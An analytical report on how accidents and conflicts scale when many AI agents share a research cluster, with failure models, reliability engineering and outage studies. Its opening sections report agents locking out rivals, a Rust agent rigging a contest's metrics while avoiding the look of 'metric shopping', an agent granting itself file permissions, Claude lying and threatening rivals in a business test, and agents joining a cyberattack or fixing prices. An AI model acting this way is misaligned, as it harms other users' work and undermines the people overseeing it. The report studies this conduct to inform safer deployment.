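| Claude Mythos Preview | most runs settled within two hours, some by force that later gave way to a truce |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after force |

Mythos 5's 98% is about 118 of the 120 runs. Given that sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 94% and nearly 100%, so chance can't explain the difference from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

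In many of the truces, agents recognised that the others were following different instructions. They apologised in notes or in the messages attached to their code changes, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

The conflict also ends if all but one of the agents give up, but the program is then written in the remaining agent's language, whether or not anyone would have chosen that language.

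Some truces have a similar problem. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their original instructions. It would have been better to ask a person, because a user might have wanted Go for reasons unrelated to speed, such as having a team that already knew the language.

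### Why more capable models still used force

The 98% figure describes only how the Mythos 5 runs ended, and agents used force earlier in some of them. A run counts as a truce even if one agent locks the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively.

Anthropic's explanation is that a model can be better at carrying out actions without being better at coordinating, and that more skill lets it use force sooner. A weaker agent may try to lock out its rivals and fail, which leaves them free to retaliate and prolongs the fight. A stronger agent may lock them out at the first attempt, which shortens the fight, but its skill doesn't make it less likely to use force.

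Anthropic suspects that two other factors matter more: whether a model considers what other agents are trying to do and how they will react, and whether it knows when to stop and ask a person. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider other agents' goals and reactions. People want agents that can overcome problems without help, but an agent that treats another agent as a problem to overcome can do a lot of damage. Both suggestions are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't describe a test that changed either factor while keeping the model the same.

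On a cluster, even a brief use of force can destroy another agent's work. If an agent stops a rival's training job and realises its mistake an hour later, the rival can restart the job but loses all the training since the last checkpoint.

### Mistaken hostility or removing obstacles?

Agents may fight because they mistake interference for hostility. This fits Anthropic's observations that every model assumed the obstruction was deliberate and that some conflicts ended once the agents understood one another's instructions. If this mistake is the main cause, telling agents about each other at the start should prevent most of the fighting.

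Alternatively, agents may remove whatever blocks their task, whether or not they consider it hostile. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off two others even though it recognised that this could harm "real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. The Rust agent in the contest also knew what its rivals wanted and still tried to bias the result.

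Mythos 5 sometimes removes obstacles when no other agent is involved. In one evaluation that Anthropic describes, the model lacked permission to edit the files it needed for its task, so it set up a way to give itself access and told the user what it had done. In the mathematics case, some agents resisted even though they thought the obstacle was an automatic filter rather than a hostile rival.

The goal of removing obstacles seems to explain more of this evidence than a mistaken belief that other agents are hostile. Some agents used force against others they knew to be innocent, and agents behaved similarly when there was no rival. But the mistaken belief probably makes conflicts worse, because it gives an agent a reason to retaliate as well as to clear its path. The evidence on motives comes largely from what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not fully reflect why they acted.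 A better test would repeat the migration experiment but tell every agent from the start that the others had legitimate instructions for different languages. If the agents still used force, a mistaken belief in hostility could not be the main cause.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that more aggressive reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) may make agents overeager. Subtler mistakes could then cause conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

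Anderson also reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and partly to training on business tasks. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Some hostility between agents is therefore a side effect of particular training, which a developer can change.

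Training agents to give way more easily has its own risks. Anderson points to OpenAI agents that coordinated a real cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Some justified continuing because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them so deferential. Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense without such pressure. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, competing sellers with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

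### From the experiment to an ordinary cluster

The migration experiment made conflict almost unavoidable, because success for one agent meant failure for the other two. Most agents on a research cluster have compatible tasks, such as testing different learning rates, and can all succeed if they share the machines sensibly. So we can't infer from the experiment how often such agents would fight.

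The mathematics case is more relevant to an ordinary cluster, because those agents fought without being given incompatible goals. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real deployment inspired the migration experiment. It doesn't identify that behaviour, but it uses the phrase "turf war" for both the mathematics case and the experiment, so the mathematics case may have been the inspiration. If so, the two accounts contain only one known conflict outside a deliberate test.

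The experiment also differs from ordinary cluster use in its permissions. At least one agent had root access (full administrative control) to the machine that ran the shared program, so it could cut off the others. Ordinary cluster users don't have root access, and their agents normally can't stop another user's processes. Agents that share one researcher's account usually can stop each other's processes, so giving them separate permissions may help. That alone wouldn't have prevented the flood of requests in Anthropic's job queue experiment.

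The agents in the experiment were also copies of one model, and they didn't know about each other at first. Both conditions are realistic for a laboratory that starts many agents from one harness and leaves them running overnight. Agents running different models might misunderstand one another more often, or might be less likely to escalate in the same way at the same moment. Anthropic used three agents in every run, so the results don't show whether thirty would fight more often or take longer to agree on a truce.

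## How should accidents grow with the number of agents?

A laboratory that goes from 100 agents to 10,000, each doing as much work as before, should expect at least a hundred times as many accidents. How far the increase exceeds a hundredfold depends mainly on how often agents interfere with each other. A simple model adds the accidents that agents have alone to those between pairs of agents. The rates used here are invented, but the formulas work with any rates.

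### Accidents alone and in pairs

Some accidents, such as cancelling the wrong jobs, need only one agent. If each agent causes these accidents at an average rate of a per hour, n agents cause an average of a·n per hour.

Other accidents need two agents, such as a lost update. Each of the n agents can pair up with n−1 others, and multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If each pair has an average of b accidents per hour, the total per hour is

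A(n) = a·n + b·n(n−1)/2

Suppose a is 1 in 10,000 per agent-hour (one agent running for an hour) and b is 1 in 10 million per pair-hour (two agents running at once for an hour):

| Agents | Solo accidents per hour | Pair accidents per hour | Share from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 83% |

Solo and pair accidents are equally common when n = 1 + 2a/b, which is 2,001 agents at these rates. Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 makes solo accidents 100 times as frequent and pair accidents about 10,000 times as frequent.

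With 100 agents, the laboratory would wait an average of about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, for a pair accident, and would have about 20 solo accidents in the meantime. It could reasonably conclude that careless individual agents were its only problem. Gray, Helland and colleagues (1996), in *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, warned of the same mistake with databases that keep a full copy of the data on each of several machines. A prototype with two machines works well, but conflicts become far more frequent when the operator adds many more machines.

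The formula treats all pairs of agents alike, although many pairs never use the same resource. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, note that n(n−1)/2 is an upper limit on the relationships between agents and doesn't count actual interactions. The rate b is therefore an average over pairs that collide often and pairs that can't collide.

### What determines the pair rate

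For overwritten files, we can work out b from how agents behave. Suppose each agent saves r files an hour, chosen at random from M files, and each save comes a time T after the agent read the file. During that gap, a second agent makes rT saves on average, and each has a 1 in M chance of hitting the same file. The first agent therefore overwrites the second's work r × rT/M times an hour. The second does the same to the first, which doubles the rate. If a fraction h of these overwrites does harm, then

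b = 2r²Th/M

For example, with six saves an hour, a gap of six minutes (0.1 hours), 7.2 million files and one harmful overwrite in ten, b is 1 in 10 million.

Real agents don't choose files at random, so a single busy file can matter more than thousands of extra agents. If 1% of all saves went to one shared list of results, two saves would hit the same file about once in 10,000 times instead of once in 7.2 million. That would multiply b by about 720. With as few as four agents, pairs would then cause more accidents than agents working alone.

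The gap T can also grow with n, for instance if the agents all wait in the same queue between reading a file and using it. If T doubles whenever n doubles, b doubles too, and pair accidents grow roughly with the cube of n. Gray and colleagues found cubic growth for a similar reason. In one of their designs, every update has to reach every copy of the database in turn. With ten times as many machines, ten times as many updates start each second and each takes ten times as long, so a hundred times as many are in progress at any moment. Ten times as many updates can each collide with a hundred times as many others, so conflicts are a thousand times as frequent.

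Their calculation for machines that work offline better fits agents that edit private copies and merge later. Each machine edits its own copy for a day and then exchanges changes with the rest. Conflicts grow with the square of the number of machines and in proportion to the time spent offline, so merging twice as often roughly halves them.

### Closed groups

If the laboratory divides its agents into groups of 20 that share files only within the group, each group has 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. With 10,000 agents there are 500 groups, so the number of pairs that can collide falls from about 50 million to 95,000. At the same b, pair accidents fall from five an hour to about 0.01 an hour, or about one every four days.

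In general, splitting n agents into groups of g gives n(g−1)/2 pairs within groups, which grows in proportion to n if the group size is fixed. Doubling the number of agents then doubles the pair accidents instead of quadrupling them, and pair accidents stay at about 1% of solo accidents however many groups there are.

This assumes that the groups are closed. If 1% of the pairs in different groups still share something, such as a common configuration file, they add 499,000 pairs and about 0.05 accidents an hour, five times as many as occur inside all the groups together.

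The calculation also assumes that b stays the same inside a group. But a laboratory would naturally group agents that work on the same project, and these agents probably collide much more often than agents picked at random. If all five accidents an hour happened within projects, drawing a boundary around each project would prevent none of them. Boundaries help only if they stop agents from sharing something they would otherwise share.

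Giving new agents new files has a similar effect without formal groups. In the formula for b, if M grows in proportion to n, b falls as agents are added and pair accidents grow only linearly. Gray and colleagues found the same for deadlocks, in which each update waits for data that another holds. With a fixed amount of data, ten times as many machines produce a thousand times as many deadlocks, but only ten times as many if the data grows with the machines.

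### More work or the same work faster

So far, extra agents have meant extra work. A laboratory might instead use them to finish the same work sooner. If the work takes W agent-hours in total, n agents need W/n hours. Multiplying the hourly rates by that time gives

solo accidents = aW

pair accidents = b(n−1)W/2

The number of solo accidents no longer depends on n, and pair accidents grow in proportion to n−1 instead of roughly with its square. For 10,000 agent-hours of work at the same invented rates:

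| Agents | Time needed | Solo accidents | Pair accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 hours | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 5 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 1 | 5 |

The laboratory with 10,000 agents saves about four days compared with the one that uses 100, but it has about five more accidents. Whether the time saved justifies the extra accidents depends on how serious they are. If the agents work in closed groups of 20, the same work leads to about 0.01 pair accidents, whether one group does all of it or 500 groups share it.

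Engineers make the same distinction when they measure the speed of parallel computers. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, explain that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, while Gustafson's version lets the work grow with the number of processors. The two laws therefore give very different estimates of speedup for the same machine.

In practice, W is unlikely to stay fixed. Agents may spend time coordinating or repeating one another's work. When Wu and colleagues had between 1 and 32 agents build the same web applications, total token use kept rising with the number of agents. Solo accidents would then rise somewhat too, even on the same task. People may also respond to faster results by asking for more experiments, which brings back the steeper growth of the original model.

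### Capacity limits

The pair formula rises smoothly, but accidents from overload can go from almost none to constant over a small range, as in the scheduler queue described earlier. Suppose a service can handle 130 agents at a time, and each agent uses it 10% of the time, at random moments unrelated to the others:

| Agents | Average number using the service | Share of time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
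| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,100 | 110 | 2% |
| 1,200 | 120 | 16% |
| 1,300 | 130 | 48% |

Increasing the number of agents by 30% makes an overload almost 500 times as likely at any given moment. No value of b reproduces this, because the overload isn't caused by any particular pair. A laboratory that fitted the pair formula to its records at 1,000 agents would predict about 1.7 times as many pair accidents at 1,300 and miss the increase in overloads.

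The table also depends on agents using the service at unrelated moments. Two hundred agents that each use it 10% of the time would occupy 20 places on average and almost never reach the limit. But if all 200 use it at the same moments, the service is overloaded 10% of the time.

### Failures with a common cause

Agents may well act at the same moment, since copies of one model often make the same choice, as they did with the branch name. Reliability engineers have for decades studied a similar problem in safety equipment, called common-cause failure, in which several parts fail because of one shared cause. For example, a plant may have two pressure sensors so that one still works if the other fails, but both can fail if the same technician miscalibrated them.

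In their Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a wrong instruction, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several parts to it, such as the same software, procedures or location. For agents started from one harness, the model and the prompt are obvious coupling factors.

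The most common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each part's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones, and assumes that every common-cause failure makes all the parts fail at once. The beta factor is the fraction of a part's failures that have a common cause.

Suppose 100 agents each fail once every 1,000 hours on average, and the beta factor is 10%:

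| | All failures independent | Beta factor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent failures per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that two given agents both fail in the same hour | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same hour | 1 in 10^300 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Failures arrive together more often, but their average number doesn't change, so a laboratory that tracks only the average would miss the difference. An event that would never happen if agents were independent now happens about once every 14 months.

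Failures that happen at the same time are interference accidents only if the agents could have prevented them by taking turns, as when all 100 agents relaunch their jobs in the same minute and overload a file system.

#### How large is the shared fraction?

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives hardware beta factors between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process their signals. They note that critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems.

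The fraction may be much larger for copies of one AI model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to the other. When both ran on the same model and at least one failed a task, both failed it 90% of the time. If the two failed equally often, each failed about 95% of the tasks that the other failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association between their failures. When the models already differed, choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

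The 95% isn't a beta factor for a cluster, because both agents worked on the same task. Both could have failed because the task was hard, and a poor handover could have spoiled the second agent's work. Agents on unrelated experiments should fail together less often. Even so, this result makes it hard to defend treating copies of one model as independent.

Using different models may not solve the problem either. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the beta factor to three agents that read chemical hazard statements and vote on the answer. They note that agents built on different models typically still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data. They calculate results for shared fractions from 0 to 100% instead of relying on one estimate, which seems sensible for a laboratory too.

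#### All at once or a few at a time

In many cases, a shared cause doesn't affect every agent. In the branch-name experiment, for example, 12 of the 30 agents did not make the common choice. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares models that agree on how often any two parts fail together but disagree on how many fail in total, which shows that pairwise failure rates alone can't determine the total.

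Under the beta-factor model above, each of the 100 agents fails once every 1,000 hours, and all 100 fail together once every 10,000 hours. Suppose instead that a shared shock, such as a confusing error message, arrives every 100 hours and gives each agent an independent 10% chance of failing. Each agent still fails once every 1,000 hours, and any two still fail together once every 10,000 hours, because both fail in 1% of shocks. But now about ten agents fail together every four days, instead of all 100 every 14 months.

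A file system that can handle ten simultaneous relaunches but not a hundred would be safe in the second case but not the first. To tell the two cases apart, an operator has to record how many agents fail in each event.

### Throughput and the Universal Scalability Law

Performance engineers have a well-known formula with a pair term of its own. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) traces the Universal Scalability Law to work that Neil Gunther published in 1993. It predicts throughput, the number of tasks a system completes per unit of time. With n agents, throughput relative to that of one agent is

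C(n) = n / (1 + α(n−1) + βn(n−1))

If agents never delayed each other, α and β would both be zero and n agents would do n times the work of one. The contention term, α, covers time spent queuing for something only one agent can use at a time. The coherency term, β, covers time spent keeping copies of data consistent. β is multiplied by n(n−1) because each agent may have to exchange changes with every other. This β is unrelated to the beta factor.

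When β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and throughput levels off at 1/α. When β is above zero, throughput peaks and then falls. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) puts the peak at √((1−α)/β) and proves that the law corresponds to a worst case in which every requester sends a request to the shared resource at the same moment, and the time to handle each request grows with the number waiting.

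Holtman and Gunther fitted the law to measurements of WebSphere, software that runs business applications, and obtained α = 0.18169 and β = 0.00047. With those values, the formula gives:

| Users | Throughput relative to one user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 42 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 3.6 |

Adding users beyond about 42 makes the whole system slower. Gunther compares this with Brooks' law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

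The law's resemblance to the accident formula is misleading, because C(n) measures speed and not whether the work survives. If one agent's save erases another's change to the same file, both have still completed a task, so the measured throughput doesn't fall.

Throughput loss and accidents can move in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory makes agents lock a file before they edit it. The agents now wait for each other, so throughput falls and α rises, but lost updates disappear. Without the locks, throughput may scale almost perfectly while overwrites grow with the square of n. An operator should therefore not take good scaling as evidence that agents aren't interfering with each other.

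### What an operator would have to log

An operator can estimate *a* by dividing the number of solo accidents by the agent-hours, and *b* by dividing the number of pair accidents by the pair-hours. Ordinary cluster logs often lack the information required for these calculations, especially when many agents run under one account.

| What to log | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| When each agent starts and stops, under its own identifier | to count agent-hours and pair-hours |
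| Which files, directories, ports and packages each agent reads or changes, with times and versions | to find the pairs that share something, measure the gaps and catch silent overwrites |
| Each accident, the agents involved and whether taking turns would have prevented it | to separate solo accidents from pair accidents |
| Peak use of every limited resource | to keep overloads out of the estimate of b |
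| Each agent's model, prompt and harness version, and the number of agents that fail in each event | to detect common causes |

An operator who can't tell what caused each accident can still estimate a and b, more crudely, by plotting accidents per agent-hour against n. Dividing the accident formula by n gives a + b(n−1)/2, which is a straight line that starts at a for one agent and rises by b/2 for each agent added. This method needs data from similar tasks at several values of n. A sudden upward bend in the plot would suggest a capacity limit.

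The number of pairs depends on which ones are included. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents and found 580,913 pairs that were open in the same project at the same time. When they extended each pull request's open period by a week at both ends, the number rose to 11.9 million. For the same number of accidents, an estimate of b based on the wider definition would be about one-twentieth as large.

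Xu and colleagues also merged a sample of the pairs and found that 19.8% of those by the same coding agent, such as two by OpenAI's Codex, had text conflicts. This isn't an estimate of b, because it doesn't account for how long each pair was open. Git also reports such conflicts before they do harm, so most would not count as accidents.

An operator needs to know which version of the code each agent started from, as well as which files it edited. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) found that in 79 of 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests had changed no file in common. Git compares both branches with their last shared version, so a branch also brings in changes that other people made before its agent started.

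Collecting enough accidents to estimate b may be the hardest part. At the invented rates, 2,000 agents would produce ten pair accidents in about 50 hours, but 100 agents would take more than two years. Even ten accidents would leave b uncertain by about a third in either direction.

A clean record with a few agents is weak evidence that many agents will run safely. A hundred agents running for a week accumulate 831,600 pair-hours. If accidents are independent and b is 3/831,600 per pair-hour, or about 1 in 277,000, the chance of seeing none that week is still about 5%, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. With 10,000 agents that all share with each other, the same b would mean about 180 pair accidents an hour.

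## What do outage records of large computer systems say about scale?

Measuring the accident rates in these formulas would take many agents and a lot of time. Conventional computer systems have run at large scale for decades, and engineers and researchers have recorded their failures. These records are good evidence on which kinds of failure grow with a system, though they can't be used to determine accident rates for agents.

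### Hardware failures and the number of nodes

In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of records from two clusters that researchers at Meta share. One had about 16,000 GPUs (the processors that train most AI models) and the other about 8,000, with eight GPUs in each node. Together, the clusters ran 4 million jobs. A large training job needs all its nodes at once, so a single failed node stops the whole job.

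If each node fails r times a day on average, a job on N nodes fails N × r times a day, and the mean time to failure is 1/(N × r) days. On the larger cluster, r was 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days (one node running for a day). The formula then gives:

| GPUs in the job | Nodes | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 154 days |
| 1,024 | 128 | 29 hours |
| 4,096 | 512 | 7 hours |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 1.8 hours |
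| 131,072 | 16,384 | 14 minutes |

The last two rows are projections, but Kokolis and colleagues found that the formula matched real failures well for jobs using 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. Their figure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs is probably a mistake, because the same paper gives about 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

Failures therefore rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, and a node in a large job was about as reliable as one in a medium-sized job. The accident formula gives the same pattern for agents that never interfere with each other.

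However, the rate per node changed a lot over time. On the larger cluster it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, although the cluster stayed the same size. A faulty driver caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of nodes with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. New health checks also raised the recorded rate by detecting failures the old checks had missed. A laboratory that triples its number of agents during a period like this could easily blame the agents for an increase they didn't cause.

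Comparing systems of different sizes can be just as misleading. Nodes in Meta's larger cluster failed almost three times as often as those in the smaller one, which had 2.34 failures per 1,000 node-days. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the larger cluster's workloads may have strained its GPUs more, so the difference isn't good evidence that size made each node less reliable.

### When one failure stops everyone

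Hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs on the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time. Larger jobs fail more often, and each failure wastes more work.

Kokolis and colleagues assume that jobs save a checkpoint every hour, so a job loses half an hour of work per failure on average. At the rate in the table, a job with 1,024 GPUs fails 0.83 times a day and loses about 430 GPU-hours. A job with four times as many GPUs (4,096) fails 3.3 times a day and loses about 6,800 GPU-hours, 16 times as much.

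This loss grows with the square of the number of GPUs, even though no two GPUs interfere with each other. The same could happen with agents. In Cursor's browser project, one small error could halt the whole system. If each of n agents makes such errors at a constant rate, and each error stops all n agents for ten minutes, the total working time lost grows with the square of n. Growth like this therefore doesn't prove that pairs of agents are colliding. To find the cause, a laboratory has to count failures separately from the time lost to each one.

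Hardware causes a much smaller share of outages when a system can continue without the failed part. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017, attributes only 2% of outages to hardware. Agents running separate experiments are more like Google's services, because if one crashes, the others can continue. Agents that all wait for one another's results are more like a large training job.

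### Software that fails beyond a certain size

Some software works well on a small system and fails on a large one. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) covers 38 such faults in widely used systems. One fault affected Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many nodes. A customer could add 50 nodes to a cluster of 50 without trouble, but adding 200 nodes to a cluster of 200 made it unstable.

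When nodes join, Cassandra recalculates which node stores which data. In the faulty version, the time this took grew roughly with the cube of the number of nodes. Cassandra's nodes also regularly send each other messages about which of them are running. A node busy with the calculation passed these messages on late, so other nodes marked working nodes as dead, and users could no longer reach some of the data.

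With four times as many nodes, the calculation takes about 64 times as long. If it takes 0.05 seconds on the smaller cluster, it takes about 3.2 seconds on the larger one. A delay of 0.05 seconds does no harm, so developers testing on the smaller cluster would see no symptoms from which to predict the failure.

The fault returned several times after the developers first fixed it. They made the calculation faster, but a new feature then divided each node into many virtual ones, for example 256, which made the calculation slow again, so they redesigned it. About a year later, another change made the calculation block the processing of messages, and the instability returned. It came back again when a customer started more than 500 nodes from scratch, which used a different part of the code. The developers who had to fix this didn't have a cluster that large to test on. Even a successful test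 at full scale may therefore stop being valid when the software changes.

Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, carried out a much larger study. They examined reports from ten systems and found 444 faults that appear only when something grows past a certain size:

| What had to grow | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
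| Stored data, such as the number of files or tables | 176 | 40% |
| Load, such as the number of requests or jobs | 154 | 35% |
| Number of machines | 98 | 22% |
| Number of simultaneous failures | 16 | 4% |

Growth in load or data triggered 330 of the 444 faults (74%). A laboratory that adds agents without adding machines could therefore still see faults of this kind, because more agents usually mean more requests and more files.

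The faulty code can look harmless. In one case, the resource manager YARN built a single log message listing every node being retired. With 2,000 or more nodes, the message used up the available memory and YARN crashed. A harness that puts the status of all its agents into one message could fail the same way.

Zhu and colleagues found 444 faults of this kind among more than 199,000 problem reports, or about 0.2%, though they may have missed some because they had to search by hand. Many more may go unnoticed until a system grows. The researchers also built a tool that looks for such faults on a single machine. In the latest stable versions of three systems, it found 334 pieces of code that they judged to be problematic. Developers had confirmed five of these when the study came out.

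### Timing bugs need few nodes but many chances

Most failures can occur without a large system. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems. Almost all could occur with three nodes or fewer.

Leesatapornwongsa (2017), in *Unearthing Concurrency and Scalability Bugs in Cloud-Scale Distributed Systems*, reached a similar result for timing bugs, which appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. The part of this work known as TaxDC covers 104 bugs in four systems. In one case, one machine sent a node a command to start a task and another sent a command to cancel it, but the cancellation arrived first. The node ignored the cancellation because it had no such task yet, and then started the task anyway. An agent could cause the same problem by cancelling an experiment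 that another agent is still submitting.

Over 90% of the timing bugs involved at most three nodes, which fits the decision to model interference between agents mainly in pairs. Size still matters, because a system that runs more tasks will encounter rare timings more often. If an unlucky order of events comes up once in every million tasks, it would occur about once a day in a production system that runs a million tasks a day, but only once in almost three years in a test system that runs 1,000. A small test will therefore rarely find the bug by chance, even though three nodes are enough to reproduce it once somebody knows what to look for.

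The reports fit this explanation. Users or operators found 46% of the timing bugs after the systems were already in use, while failed unit tests (checks of small pieces of code) revealed only 10%. The reports don't include how the rest were found. Tests also miss these bugs because 63% of them also require a fault, such as a crash or a timeout, which may never happen in a short test on healthy machines.

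The first error was silent in 47% of the timing bugs, for example an inconsistency between two copies of the data. That share is much higher than in the study of 120 failures between systems described earlier, most of which involved a crash. The two studies measured different things, however, because a silent first error can still lead to a crash later.

Leesatapornwongsa warns against generalising from these percentages because the mix of bugs differed greatly between the four systems. The sample also contains only bugs that developers had fixed and described clearly. Bugs that involve many nodes are harder to diagnose, so they may be more common in practice than in the sample.

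### Outages that follow changes

The *Introduction* to Google's book on how it runs its services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's analysis of its outage reports gives a similar total of 68%, with new versions of programs triggering 37% of outages and new configurations triggering 31%. Changes in user behavior triggered another 9%.

Public reports give a lower share. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) collected news stories and company reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They found no cause for 355 of them. Among the other 242 outages, 54 involved an upgrade and 34 a wrong configuration. Seven involved both, so these two causes account for 81 outages, or about a third of those with a known cause.

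The difference probably reflects what each group could see. Google's engineers knew what had changed just before an outage, while Gunawi and colleagues used only the causes stated in public reports. They labelled 51 outages as software bugs and linked only seven of these to an upgrade as well, but some of the other bugs may have arrived with an upgrade that the company didn't mention. Google's figure is therefore better evidence on triggers, but it covers only one company. In *Incidents*, an engineer's analysis of a different set of incidents, changes triggered about a third of the total harm to customers. This figure measures harm, not the number of outages, so we can't compare it directly with the other two.

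None of these figures gives the risk of a single change. Suppose a company has ten outages a month and changes cause seven of them. If it makes 10,000 changes a month, about one in 1,400 causes an outage, but if it makes 100, about one in 14 does. Google doesn't publish the number of changes alongside its estimate.

If the risk per change stays constant, twice as many changes should cause twice as many outages. The records are consistent with this but don't test it. The same reasoning suggests counting the changes agents make to anything they share, as well as the agents themselves. A hundred agents that each work on private copies may put a cluster at less risk than ten that keep upgrading shared packages.

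### Backups with the same fault

Failures of networks, power supplies, storage and servers caused many of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues studied, even though cloud services normally keep backups. Sometimes the backup failed too, because it ran the same software. In one outage, a main network device and its backup had the same memory fault. In another, several data servers developed the same memory leak because they lost contact with one dead server.

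These are common-cause failures. An agent that checks or replaces another running on the same model and prompt could fail for the same reason.

### Trouble caused by human users

People who share a research cluster are the closest precedent for agents, because they also write their own programs, submit jobs and compete for the same machines. In the Meta study, when an important job fails, the scheduler restarts it and may stop less important jobs to make room. One job with 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times, which interrupted other jobs 548 times.

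The interrupted jobs were using over 7,000 GPUs, so if each lost half an hour of work, the loss was about 3,500 GPU-hours. This would not have happened if the jobs had run one at a time, so it meets the definition of an interference accident, with jobs in place of agents. Across the larger cluster, the same kind of interruption, in which the scheduler stops jobs to make room for a failed one, accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures.

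Users' experiments also seem to have brought down nodes. Jobs with eight GPUs failed about once every 48 days, roughly three times as often as the formula predicts. Kokolis and colleagues attribute the irregular results for small jobs mostly to experiments that made several nodes fail together. On the smaller cluster, one group of related jobs caused several such failures. The formula can't predict them because it treats failures as independent of what people run.

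Errors in a job's own program or its surroundings stopped far more jobs than hardware failures did. On the larger cluster, 24% of jobs ended with an error code, over a hundred times the share affected by hardware failures. Most of these errors were probably ordinary bugs that would have occurred even on an empty cluster. Kokolis and colleagues list interference from users' programs as a possible cause of failures in a node's system services, but don't count how often it happened.

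In similar cases, users overloaded the schedulers at Stanford and the Technical University of Denmark. Such cases show that one careless user can disrupt a whole cluster, but they don't show whether a cluster with 1,000 users has more than ten times as much trouble as one with 100.

Large crowds can also overload a service without anyone being careless. Gunawi and colleagues found outages caused by surges of users on Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve and at the opening of the World Cup. One service recovered from an outage and immediately failed again because millions of users reconnected at once. People usually need an outside event to act in unison like this, but copies of one model may need only the same prompt and starting time, as when 18 agents chose the same branch name.

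### How far the comparison with agents holds

A node runs a fixed program, while an agent decides what to do as it works. Engineers can often reproduce a node's failure, correct the program and expect the correction to last. An agent may respond differently the next time, which makes its mistakes harder to reproduce, though it may also notice a problem and avoid it. A node doesn't become more aggressive when its cluster grows, but agents can change their behaviour when others are present. For example, the Mythos 5 agents that shared a directory at Anthropic began attacking each other.

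It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that mistakes agents make on their own grow in proportion to the number of agents, as hardware failures do with the size of a system, but not that everything agents do in groups grows this way. The rate of mistakes has to be measured on agents, and it may change suddenly with a new model or prompt.

Thresholds carry over more directly, because they are part of the software that agents use. A scheduler with a limit of 10,000 jobs rejects the next one whether a person, a script or an agent submits it. Agents may also reach undiscovered limits, because they can send combinations of requests that the developers never tested.

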